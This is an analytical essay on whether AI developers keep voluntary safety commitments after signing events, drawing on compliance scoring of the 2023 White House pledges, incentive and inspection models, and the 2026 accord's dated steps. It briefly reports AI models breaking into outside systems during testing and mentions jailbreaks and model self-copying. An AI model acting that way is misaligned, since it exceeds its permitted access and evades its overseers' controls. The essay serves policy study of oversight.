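# Whether one-off safety commitments by AI developers last

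## One-off commitments, continuing incentives and how compliance is measured

Since 2023, the companies that develop the most advanced AI systems have made most of their public safety promises at events. Seven gave pledges to the White House in July 2023, sixteen signed a list of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and executives of six signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Such an event lasts a day or two, but the companies keep releasing models for years afterwards, and the question is whether they also keep doing the safety work they promised.

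In December 2026 the White House and the signatories of the newest AI safety accord set dates for parts of it, the last of them 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. So from February 2027 the signatories will need a reason other than a deadline to keep the controls running. Aid donors, the European Union and certifying bodies have had the same problem for decades with borrowers, candidate countries and factories, and their records are much longer than the AI record.

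### The terms

A *one-off commitment* is a promise a company makes, or a test it passes, at one moment, with no built-in reward for or check on its conduct afterwards. The 2023 White House pledges are an example. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor whether the companies carried them out. A *milestone* is the date or event at which others judge a commitment and the company receives its reward, such as the February 2025 AI summit in France, which was the deadline for the Seoul signatories to publish their safety policies. A *continuing incentive* is a reward or penalty that depends on conduct in every period, such as a fine that the law lets a regulator impose on an AI developer for a breach in any year. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which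 model capabilities count as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy.

*Compliance* means keeping a promise, as distinct from signing it or publishing a document about it. *Decay* is a fall in compliance after a milestone, relative to its level at the milestone.

"One-off" describes the incentive, which the wording of a promise can hide. The companies that signed in 2023 stated that they intended to follow their pledges until regulation on the same issues took effect, which could be many years. The Seoul signatories undertook to "continually invest" in their ability to manage risk (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, copy held by the policy archive AGORA). Neither promise has run out on paper. But the companies received credit for signing on the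 day they signed, and that part of the reward does not depend on what they did in the following year.

### From pledge to law

Commitments lie on a scale from one-off to continuing, with a single undated pledge at the weak end. A deadline strengthens a pledge by setting one date when outsiders can judge whether the company delivered. After that date, the company is in roughly the same position as if the pledge had been undated. A deadline may also cover only part of a promise. In Seoul, the companies promised to assess risks, set thresholds, assign staff and report on all of it, but only the publication of a framework had a deadline.

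A certificate that must be renewed gives its holder a more lasting incentive to comply, because the holder can lose it. Many certifying bodies add surveillance audits, which are smaller checks between the first certification and the renewal. Annual reporting shortens the interval further, although companies usually write the reports themselves, and a poor one may have no consequences. As a modest step in this direction, Wang and colleagues recommended that, six months after signing a pledge, AI companies publicly report what they had done about each commitment.

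A legal duty backed by fines is at the strong end of the range. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes how safety frameworks have begun to move towards such a duty. California requires large developers to publish a framework and, within thirty days of any material modification, to publish the new version with a justification. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to give each update to the EU's AI Office. On paper, a duty like this applies in every period. It works as a continuing incentive only if someone detects breaches and acts on them, so a law that nobody enforces belongs much nearer the weak end.

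The order in the middle of the scale is rough because it combines how often someone checks the company with how much the company loses if they find a breach, and a commitment can rank high on one and low on the other. A three-year certificate with a serious penalty for failure might discipline a company more than an annual report that nobody reads, or the company might let its standards slip for two and a half of the three years.

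### Four things a study can measure

Studies of "compliance" measure at least four different things, and a good result on one of them is weak evidence about the next.

Signing is the easiest part of compliance to check, because it only takes a list of names. The UK government's press release from the first day of the Seoul summit, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists sixteen companies. The next easiest is publication, which means checking whether the promised framework, test report or audit summary exists and what is in it. In March 2025, after the deadline, the evaluation organisation METR counted twenty companies that had joined the Seoul commitments and twelve that had published a policy of the promised kind, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It is harder to check what happens inside the company, including whether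 staff run the tests, which version of the model they test, and whether a bad result delays a release. The hardest thing to measure is the harm these practices avoid, which is the purpose of the commitments.

A company can sign a pledge and publish a framework without doing what the framework says. Suppose an invented company, Calder AI, signs a summit pledge in May and publishes its framework on time the following February. In it, Calder promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and to hold back any model that scores above a threshold. Over the next year it releases three models. It tests the first a month after release, because a competitor has just launched. It tests an early version of the second, then trains the model for another six weeks without repeating the test. It doesn't test the third, which managers describe as a minor update. Calder would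 get full marks in a study that counted signatures or published frameworks, even though it kept its testing promise for none of the three releases.

In this pattern, a company keeps a formal policy while its daily practice departs from it. Researchers on organisations commonly call such a gap *decoupling*, according to *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of their work. Calder need not have planned this, since each of the three decisions could have looked reasonable to the person who made it.

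A developer can also follow its safety practices without preventing harm. Even if Calder had run every test on time, the tests could have missed the danger. In a November 2026 research paper, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Avoided harm is also very hard to observe, because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the safeguard. A year without a catastrophe is equally consistent with good safeguards and luck.

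A study's choice of measure also limits the kinds of decay it can find. Signatures remain in place and published frameworks normally stay online, so counts of either tend to rise and then hold steady almost regardless of what happens inside the companies. A researcher who wants to know whether safety work itself has decayed needs evidence about practice, or at least about documents that the company has to produce anew for each model.

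### What can happen after a milestone

Compliance can rise and stay up, rise and then decay, follow a sawtooth (rising before each renewal and falling in between), or fail to rise at all. The table illustrates each path with invented figures for the percentage of promised tests that a developer completes before release. In the sawtooth row, the developer has to renew a certificate two years after signing.

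| Path | Year before | Year of signing | One year after | Two years after | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise that holds | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Rise that decays | 40 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Sawtooth | 40 | 80 | 55 | 80 | 55 |
| No rise | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The flat line can mean that a developer ignored its promise, if its compliance stayed at 40%, or that it kept a promise that changed nothing, if its compliance was already 95% before it signed.

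To tell the paths apart, a researcher needs at least one measurement before the milestone and two after it, all on the same scale. Without the earlier measurement, the researcher can't tell a rise that holds from a level that was always there. The second later measurement is needed to tell a rise that holds from the first year of a decline. Detecting the sawtooth also requires measurements both near a renewal and well away from one. A researcher who measured only in the years of signing and renewal would see 80 both times and conclude that the rise had held, while one who stopped a year after signing would see 80 and then 55 and report decay.

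Public health researchers have a standard method for this problem, the interrupted time series, which compares the trend in an outcome before and after a change at a known date. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend it for interventions that begin at a clearly defined point in time, and a signing ceremony is about as clearly defined as such points get. The basic model, as Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020), in the *Corrigendum to* that tutorial, give it, is

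$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 (T - T_0) X_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the outcome, $T$ is the time since the series began, $T_0$ is the time of the milestone, and $X_t$ is 0 before the milestone and 1 after it. The coefficient $\beta_0$ is the starting level, $\beta_1$ is the trend before the milestone, $\beta_2$ is the jump at the milestone, and $\beta_3$ is the change in slope afterwards. In the table, the rise that holds has a jump of 40 points and no change in slope. The rise that decays has the same jump and a $\beta_3$ of −10 points a year, so the gain would disappear after four years. The flat line has neither a jump nor a change in slope. An equation with one break does not fit the sawtooth, which needs an extra term for each renewal.

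The trend term helps show how much a pledge changed. Suppose that testing was already improving by 10 points a year before the pledge, perhaps because customers had begun to ask for it. Compliance jumps 40 points with the pledge and then stays level. By the definition above there is no decay, since compliance never falls below the level reached at the milestone. Yet on the old trend the developer would have reached that level within four years, so the pledge only brought the improvement forward.

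This is also why three measurements are a bare minimum. The equation has four unknown coefficients, and one measurement before the milestone is not enough to estimate a trend. The researcher has to assume there was none or estimate it from a comparison group, ideally similar companies that did not sign. Lopez Bernal and colleagues also say that proposing the expected shape of the effect before the analysis is essential but often omitted. Without that step, an analyst who has already seen data like the figures in the table can pick the end date that suits the conclusion.

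Very little of the evidence on AI developers meets even the minimum. Wang and colleagues scored each company once, using information available up to the end of 2024. Zhu notes that earlier assessments of safety frameworks each scored a document at a single point in time.

### Obstacles to reading the evidence

Companies choose whether to sign, and those that sign may already do most of what the promise requires. In Wang and colleagues' scoring, the seven companies that signed the White House pledges in July 2023 average 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Signing two months earlier is unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If they are right, the gap reflects which companies signed first and is little evidence of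 what signing changed. Comparing signatories with companies that refused to sign has the same weakness, because a company's reasons for refusing may also affect how it tests its models. Comparing each company with its own past reduces the problem considerably, except when a company signs because it has already decided to improve.

The standard used to measure compliance can also change. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches if they published their reasons, and Zhu's collection of frameworks from twelve developers contains 43 versions. Many revisions only tidy the wording. A *material change* alters what a commitment requires, such as its scope, the threshold that triggers it, the strength of the obligation or the consequence of a bad result. For example, a developer that promises to test every release but tests two out of four has a compliance rate of 50%. If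 it rewrites the promise to cover only "major releases", and the two it tests are the major ones, its compliance rises to 100% with no change in its behaviour. Researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a commitment has decayed, depending on whether they use the original text or the current one. A pass at one company may also not mean the same as a pass at another, because the 2026 accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

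Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies, as Kumari reported in November 2026, and outsiders mostly learn about it from what the companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues gave a company a point where they found public documentation from it showing that it had met part of a commitment, and a zero where they did not. A zero could therefore mean that the company broke its promise or that it kept the promise but never wrote about it. They acknowledge that security is a legitimate reason for silence on some subjects, such as how a company protects its model weights (the files that contain a trained model). Scores can also be too high, because they credited companies for constructive steps even where the same company did something contradictory elsewhere.

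Promises that involve a second party are easier to check than promises a company carries out alone, such as running its own safety tests, because the second party can tell when the company doesn't deliver. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. Politico reported the following April that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

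## Why compliance might fall after a milestone

The simplest reason to expect compliance to fall is that once a developer has received the reward for reaching a milestone, only its other incentives to comply remain. A small model of a single developer helps show when those incentives are enough to sustain compliance.

### One developer and one milestone

Suppose a developer promises to run a full set of safety tests every quarter. It loses $c$ a quarter to the tests in staff time, computing power and delay, but gains a private benefit $b$, for example because the tests catch faults that would have annoyed customers. If it runs the tests in every quarter up to the milestone, it receives a one-time reward $R$, such as good publicity. After the milestone, outsiders catch a breach with probability $p$ in the quarter when it happens, and the developer loses $S$ for each breach they catch.

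If the milestone comes after $T$ quarters, the developer complies up to that date when the reward exceeds the net cost of earning it:

$$R > T(c - b)$$

After that date the developer already has the reward, so it weighs up one quarter at a time. It complies when

$$b + pS \ge c$$

Suppose $c = 4$, $b = 1$, $R = 30$ and $S = 20$, in millions of dollars, with a milestone after four quarters. Testing until the milestone costs the developer a net 12 and earns it 30, so it runs the tests and gains 18. From the fifth quarter on, testing loses it 3 a quarter. It stops if outsiders catch one breach in ten, because skipping the tests then costs an expected 2 a quarter, but continues if they catch one in five, which raises the expected cost to 4. Its decision changes at $p = 0.15$, where the expected cost of skipping the tests equals the 3 it loses by running them.

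The reward does not appear in the second condition. A government that doubled it to 60 might persuade more reluctant developers to sign, but it would get no extra testing after the milestone. It would do better to pay the original 30 in ten quarterly instalments of 3, each conditional on that quarter's tests. An instalment plus the private benefit just covers the cost of testing, so the developer would comply for ten quarters even if nobody caught a breach.

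In this model, compliance drops suddenly, but the real decline may be gradual. Developers gain and lose different amounts by complying, so some would stop while others continued, and average compliance would fall only partway. Developers may also take a year or two to find out how rarely anyone checks.

### Adding a renewal

Now suppose the developer holds a certificate worth 30. An auditor comes every twelve quarters and can see only the last two, and nobody checks between audits. The developer tests in those two quarters, at a net cost of 6, and skips the other ten. It keeps its certificate while complying in only two of every twelve quarters, an extreme form of the sawtooth path.

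Suppose unannounced audits replace the scheduled one, with a one-in-ten chance of an audit in any quarter, and a developer that fails one loses the full 30. Skipping a quarter's tests then saves a net 3 but brings an expected loss of 3. The developer gains nothing by skipping, so under the rule above it complies in all twelve quarters. The auditor visits 1.2 times in twelve quarters on average, compared with once under the old schedule. One in ten is the lowest chance that works here, so a cautious auditor would visit slightly more often.

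This assumes the developer can't give up the certificate. Testing in all twelve quarters costs a net 36, which is more than the certificate is worth, so a developer free to leave the scheme would leave. If the certificate were worth 40, it would stay and comply. Stricter audits can therefore drive companies out of a voluntary scheme, a problem that doesn't arise in the same form under a legal duty.

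Both examples leave out discounting, although a developer that values money now above money later would care less about a distant penalty. They also assume that an audit always finds a breach. If an audit found a breach only half the time, the chance of an audit each quarter would have to be one in five to get the same result.

### What can keep compliance up without penalties

A developer may go on complying even when nobody can punish it for stopping. Part of the cost may already be sunk when the milestone arrives. If 3 million of the 4 million a quarter went on building the tests, running them afterwards costs only 1 million, which the private benefit covers. Stopping can also be hard, because a company that has hired a safety team and written its tests into the release procedure would have to move people and rewrite the procedure, probably over the team's objections.

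How long this lasts depends on how quickly the investment wears out. *Dynamic Certification and Reputation for Quality* (Marinovic, Skrzypacz and Varas, 2018) gives the example of American health insurers. Their staff's skills and the way they organise their work persist for some time, but the insurers have to keep spending to retain talent and keep up with changes in medicine. AI developers probably have to spend again sooner, since a test that was hard for last year's model may be too easy for this year's.

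Customers who keep checking on developers influence them much as a penalty would. *Trust or Check?* (2026), a study of users who decide how closely to monitor AI developers, finds that developers tend to provide safe systems when monitoring takes fairly few resources and punishment is meaningful. When monitoring takes too many resources or punishment is weak, developers move towards unsafe systems, and users either stop adopting them or, more worryingly, continue to. This safeguard may be weakest where the danger is greatest, because an ordinary customer can't easily check whether a company ran its tests for dangerous capabilities.

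The strongest protection against a fall in compliance is for the developer's own benefit from running the tests to outweigh the burden. The developer then needs no outside incentive after the milestone, but it would also have run the tests without the promise.

### Formal models of certification and inspection

In the renewal example, the auditor could find no trace of the ten quarters of neglect. Marinovic and colleagues study firms whose neglect can have lasting effects. In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low. Shocks arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$, and at each shock quality becomes high with a probability equal to the firm's investment at that moment. Customers see neither quality nor investment and get no outside news. They learn the firm's quality only when it pays a certifier to reveal it, and its profit depends on how likely they think high quality is.

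The firm invests when it gains enough from having high quality instead of low. Between certifications, that gain is

$$D(t) = e^{-(r+\lambda)(\tau - t)}\,D(\tau)$$

where $t$ is the time since the last certification, $\tau$ is the time at which the next one is due, and $r$ is the firm's discount rate. The gain is smallest just after a certification, because the next one is furthest away and another shock may wipe out today's investment before then. For instance, take $r = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ a year, the values in one of the paper's numerical illustrations, and a three-year certificate. On the first day the gain is about 19% of what it will be on the last, and with a year to go it is 58%.

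Whether the firm then lets its quality fall depends on what customers expect. If firms and customers base their decisions only on the firm's current reputation, Marinovic and colleagues find that the firm never invests until that reputation has reached its lowest point, so expected quality falls after each certification. Under an industry standard with fixed renewal dates, firms that reach high quality keep it if certification is cheap enough and established firms that fail to renew face lasting punishment. The interval between renewals must be short enough for the incentive on the first day to cover the cost of investing, or newly certified firms "rest on their laurels". But if the interval is too short, certification costs cancel out the value of a good reputation.

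The bleak result partly depends on the assumption that a firm investing fully never loses its high quality. Marinovic and colleagues note that if there is a small risk of losing it anyway, and certification is cheap, firms can have a reason to invest all the time even without the industry standard. Compliance therefore need not rise before each scheduled audit and fall afterwards. Much depends on whether the auditor can see the effects of earlier neglect. An auditor can probably still see that a company disbanded its safety team a year ago, but may find no sign that it skipped a test before one release.

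Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, take up the regulator's side of the problem. Their regulator can't impose fines, but it publishes what it finds and can commit to an inspection policy in advance. Even a firm that tries its hardest sometimes slips to low quality. They warn that announced dates can encourage "window dressing", with effort before an inspection and little after it. For the firm to make full effort throughout, the following has to hold at every time $t$:

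$$E\!\left[e^{-(r+\lambda)(T_{\text{next}}-t)}\right] \ge \frac{k(r+\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

Here $T_{\text{next}}$ is the date of the next inspection, $k$ is the cost of effort, and $E$ is the average over the possible dates. Effort is worthwhile now only if the next inspection is soon enough on average.

Either fixed or random inspection dates can give the firm enough incentive to comply, but fixed dates require many more inspections. With $r = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 0.2$, values that Varas and colleagues use in one illustration, and time in years, fixed inspections have to come at least every 1.4 years, while random ones need to come only every 3.2 years on average. Fixed dates give the firm more incentive than it needs just before a visit, while a constant random rate gives it just enough all the time. Varas and colleagues prove that the constant rate is the cheapest policy when the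 regulator cares only about incentives. If the regulator also values the information from inspections, the best policy can include a break after each one, followed by either an inspection on a set date or a period of random inspections.

They also allow for a firm that values quality for its own sake, like the developer with a large private benefit. On a scale where a perfect reputation is worth 1, the firm in this example would need no inspections if high quality were worth 0.22 to it directly.

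Periodic inspections can work as well as random ones, or better. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) study a long project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. They find that periodic inspections are optimal if work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones if it mainly delays breakdowns. Safety testing seems closer to delaying breakdowns, which would favor random inspections. But in *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) find that an inspector can get maximum compliance with fixed, periodic inspections when the firm reports its own lapses. The case for surprise audits of AI developers is therefore weaker if developers can be induced to report their own breaches honestly.

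All these results depend on repeated inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector with a limited number of visits, which the inspected party can count. If the inspector can commit to a strategy in advance, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as visits remain. A pledge with one deadline resembles a game with one visit, so compliance might fall once the deadline has passed.

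### Adding a competitor

None of these inspection models includes a rival that gains ground while a firm is careful. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a prize. In its main example, the race takes 100 rounds on average, working safely lowers a developer's payoff by 1 each round, and an unsafe developer moves one and a half times as fast. The prize is 10,000, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Over time, developers tend to copy the strategy with the higher payoff.

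At those values, if the chance of disaster is above roughly 78%, developers end up working safely without outside pressure. Between about a third and 78%, both developers would do better if they both worked safely, yet unsafe work spreads. Below about a third, the two do better by taking the risk. That last result is based only on the developers' payoffs, so it would be a poor guide to a disaster that also harmed other people.

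Han and colleagues then let the two developers agree beforehand to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. If a developer breaks it, its rival or an outside institution slows it down as a penalty. A developer that refuses to commit can take risks without penalty. In the middle range, this leads to less unsafe work than punishment alone for most of the penalties they try, and it doesn't discourage risk-taking in the low-risk range. But when punishing a rival sets the punisher back too much, some developers that commit and then cheat can survive.

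This is encouraging for pledges that carry penalties, but the 2023 White House pledges had none. It is also not direct evidence about whether compliance declines over time, because once an agreement is in place, each developer in the model either keeps it in every round or breaks it in every round.

### Rival explanations of a fall

If compliance falls after a milestone because the developer has already collected the reward, the fall should begin soon after the milestone, whatever the developer's rivals are doing. It should be largest for practices that are expensive and bring the developer little benefit, and compliance should recover as the next milestone approaches. Researchers can look for the same pattern around announced hospital inspections and scheduled air monitoring, because the dates are known.

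Competition can reduce compliance even when penalties stay the same. The developer in the first example kept testing when outsiders caught one breach in five, because its private benefit and expected penalty totalled 5 and testing cost 4. If a rival's launch makes delay more damaging and raises that cost to 6, the developer stops testing. Such falls should follow rivals' releases, which may come before the milestone or long after it, and should also appear among companies that never signed. They should be larger for practices that delay a release than for those that only cost money. Some safety frameworks explicitly let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without comparable ones.

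A developer may also have learned that a practice doesn't work. It might drop a test that fails to predict how models behave in use and move the staff to a better one. It would then run fewer of the promised tests without doing less safety work. If this is the reason, the change should affect particular practices, follow new evidence about them, and persist through the next audit. Independent researchers should also be able to reach the same view of the test. A company that is only cutting costs can claim to have learned something too, so what it does in place of the old test is better evidence than its explanation.

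A developer's score may also fall when its conduct has not changed. Suppose a developer meets eight of a scorer's ten criteria, and the next year the scorer adds five harder ones, of which the developer meets one. Its score falls from 80% to 60%, although it is still doing everything it did before. A fall like this happens all at once when the criteria change, tends to affect many of the companies in the comparison, and disappears if the scorer applies the old criteria to the new year's conduct.

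These causes can overlap. A developer under pressure from a rival might drop a test after the milestone and, a year later, rewrite its promise so that the test no longer counts. A researcher who scored the developer against the promise's wording at the time would see compliance fall and then recover, and could easily mistake this for a sawtooth even though the developer never ran the test again.

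## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

The White House has twice collected broad safety promises from AI developers, under presidents of different parties. Researchers have scored the companies once on the first set of promises. The first deadlines in the second set fall at the end of December 2026.

### The eight commitments of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. They promised to:

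1. test their models before release by having staff and outsiders try to make them misbehave (*red-teaming*), covering risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks
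6. publish their models' capabilities, limits and safety evaluations
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024, which made sixteen.

The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind the leaders could therefore have released its best model without being bound by any of the commitments. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best existing model. Neither version covered smaller models or modest updates.

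None of the eight commitments had a deadline, a penalty or a standard for how much testing was enough. Such loose wording would have made it hard for the White House to show that a company had broken its word. The White House promised to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities" and to take decisive action to keep Americans safe, according to CMSWire's *Biden Bags Big Seven*.

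The looseness of the commitments mattered within a year, when the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged, in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For instance, Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes that paid outsiders for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought that even a programme with many such exclusions arguably complied. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments mentioned. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, a possible precursor to self-copying.

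### What Wang and colleagues measured

Wang and colleagues scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the eight commitments. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two companies means little.

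OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, with 13.3% (four). The best figure for the average is 53.3%, which the published paper gives in its results. Its abstract gives 54%, and the abstract of Wang and colleagues' preprint gives 53%. The individual scores in the published paper average 52.5%, but Adobe's listed score of 36.7% appears to be an error, because the paper's overall average and its averages for groups that include Adobe can be reproduced only if Adobe scored 50%.

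Results varied much more between indicators than the average suggests.

| Indicator | Companies meeting it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the models can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which the models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Red-team all the risks named in the pledge | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real resources or authority | 2 |
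| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company has to describe a product to sell it. The lower rows contain more work that costs money and brings in few customers. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if companies mainly kept the promises that were already profitable. But a company's description of its product is also easier to find than evidence of how it monitors its own staff, so the same pattern could appear even if companies complied equally with every pledge.

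The average score for the commitment to secure model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which signed in July 2023, scored any points. The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9%, but that is higher than its own counts allow. Some of the zeros may mean very little because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for companies that mostly do not develop models.

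Some other low scores probably reflect silence, which the scoring counted as failure, since only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about their progress in 2024 and found some on cybersecurity and insider threats, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. The magazine relied on what companies told its journalist, so it may have been too generous, but the contrast shows how much the result depends on the type of evidence. The 17% is best read as a measure of how much companies had disclosed about their security.

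Other scores were too high. Companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking and related methods, partly because those that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The automatic passes covered four indicators and gave each of these companies 13 points of its overall score.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. All six had signed in July 2023. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 36.7%, similar to the companies that joined later. This suggests that signing early had little to do with the high scores, though the evidence is weak because it comes from one company. The Forum's members include some of the largest companies in the industry, which have more staff to carry out the commitments and write about them.

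Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, so their results can't show decay. They also searched for what a company had done "since the beginning of 2023". On some indicators, a company could therefore earn a point for something it did before signing, or for a practice it had since dropped, as long as the web page was still up. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's main model at the end of 2024, which reduces the problem. A second round with the same method could still miss decay in the other indicators, since points for past actions would carry over.

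### The change of administration in January 2025

After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Only some explicitly said they would. Inflection said its commitments remained in place, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the new administration to put less pressure on AI companies to act in the public interest.

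Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the companies' pledges, as Wang and colleagues note. The companies' conduct after the Biden administration left office would have been a good test of whether they needed pressure from the government that had asked for the pledges, but the evidence behind the scores ends three weeks before Trump's inauguration.

The companies' own accounts from that month don't supply the missing information. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done about each numbered commitment. Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon on 28 January, eight days after the inauguration, that the company continued to invest in AI safety and security "in line with those commitments". She described red-teaming, watermarking and work with industry groups, but did not go through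 the commitments one by one. Google did so in its reply, which the Brennan Center holds in the same file. Under the commitment on model weights, Google described its security framework and a new industry coalition, but no programme against insider threats.

Amazon's reply is some evidence that a signatory still stood by its pledge under the new president, but much weaker evidence about what the company did. Both companies listed things they had done, but neither stated what share of its models it had red-teamed before release, so a researcher couldn't compare the replies with another pair from 2026 to look for a decline.

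### The accord of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during testing, PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reported. The second set of promises followed on 29 September, when Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

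All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 pledges. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had been in the first group of signatories in 2023.

Under the accord, each company is to have four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. The first is internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models gaining access to systems in unintended ways. The second is an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator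 that assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The 2023 pledges were mostly about what a company should do to its models or publish about them. The accord is much more about how a company checks itself. It has no counterpart to several of the earlier promises, such as watermarking and sharing information with governments.

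Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* reported that it isn't legally binding and has no penalties and no federal agency to supervise compliance. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also reported that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

### The dates set in December

On 3 December 2026, officials from the administration's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it now owns. The White House then issued a statement with dates for each layer. CNA reported most of these dates. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes more of the statement, including that the companies agreed to announce a "roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls.

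| Layer | Continuing task in the accord | Step with a date | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and after release | Announce a roadmap for the technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| | | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
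| Board committee | Oversee the work and see that problems are fixed | Meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies say only that they "will aim" to hold the board meeting by its date. More importantly, a company can complete every dated step once and then stop. It could hire an auditor in December without letting the auditor finish an assessment in 2027, and its board committee could meet in January and not again. The reported parts of the statement give no dates or intervals for the continuing tasks, on which safety depends. The roadmaps may include them, but each company would choose its own.

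The dates are still an improvement on the 2023 pledges. By February 2027, outsiders should be able to ask each company specific questions, such as who its auditor is and whether its board committee has met. The 2023 promise to prioritise research on societal risks was too vague for questions like these.

### The dispute over the accord

Supporters think the promises make companies accountable because they are public. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke them. It adds that audits may find flaws in a company's procedures before anyone is harmed, and that courts could use the record to tell recklessness from an accident. Companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and can adapt their controls as models change. Some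 people had similarly defended the 2023 pledges, telling Transformer that they were faster than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules.

Critics reply that the companies gave up very little. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investment objects that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The negotiator considers this wording impossible to falsify and finds the accord less detailed than the 2023 pledges. The accord also leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had previously promised them.

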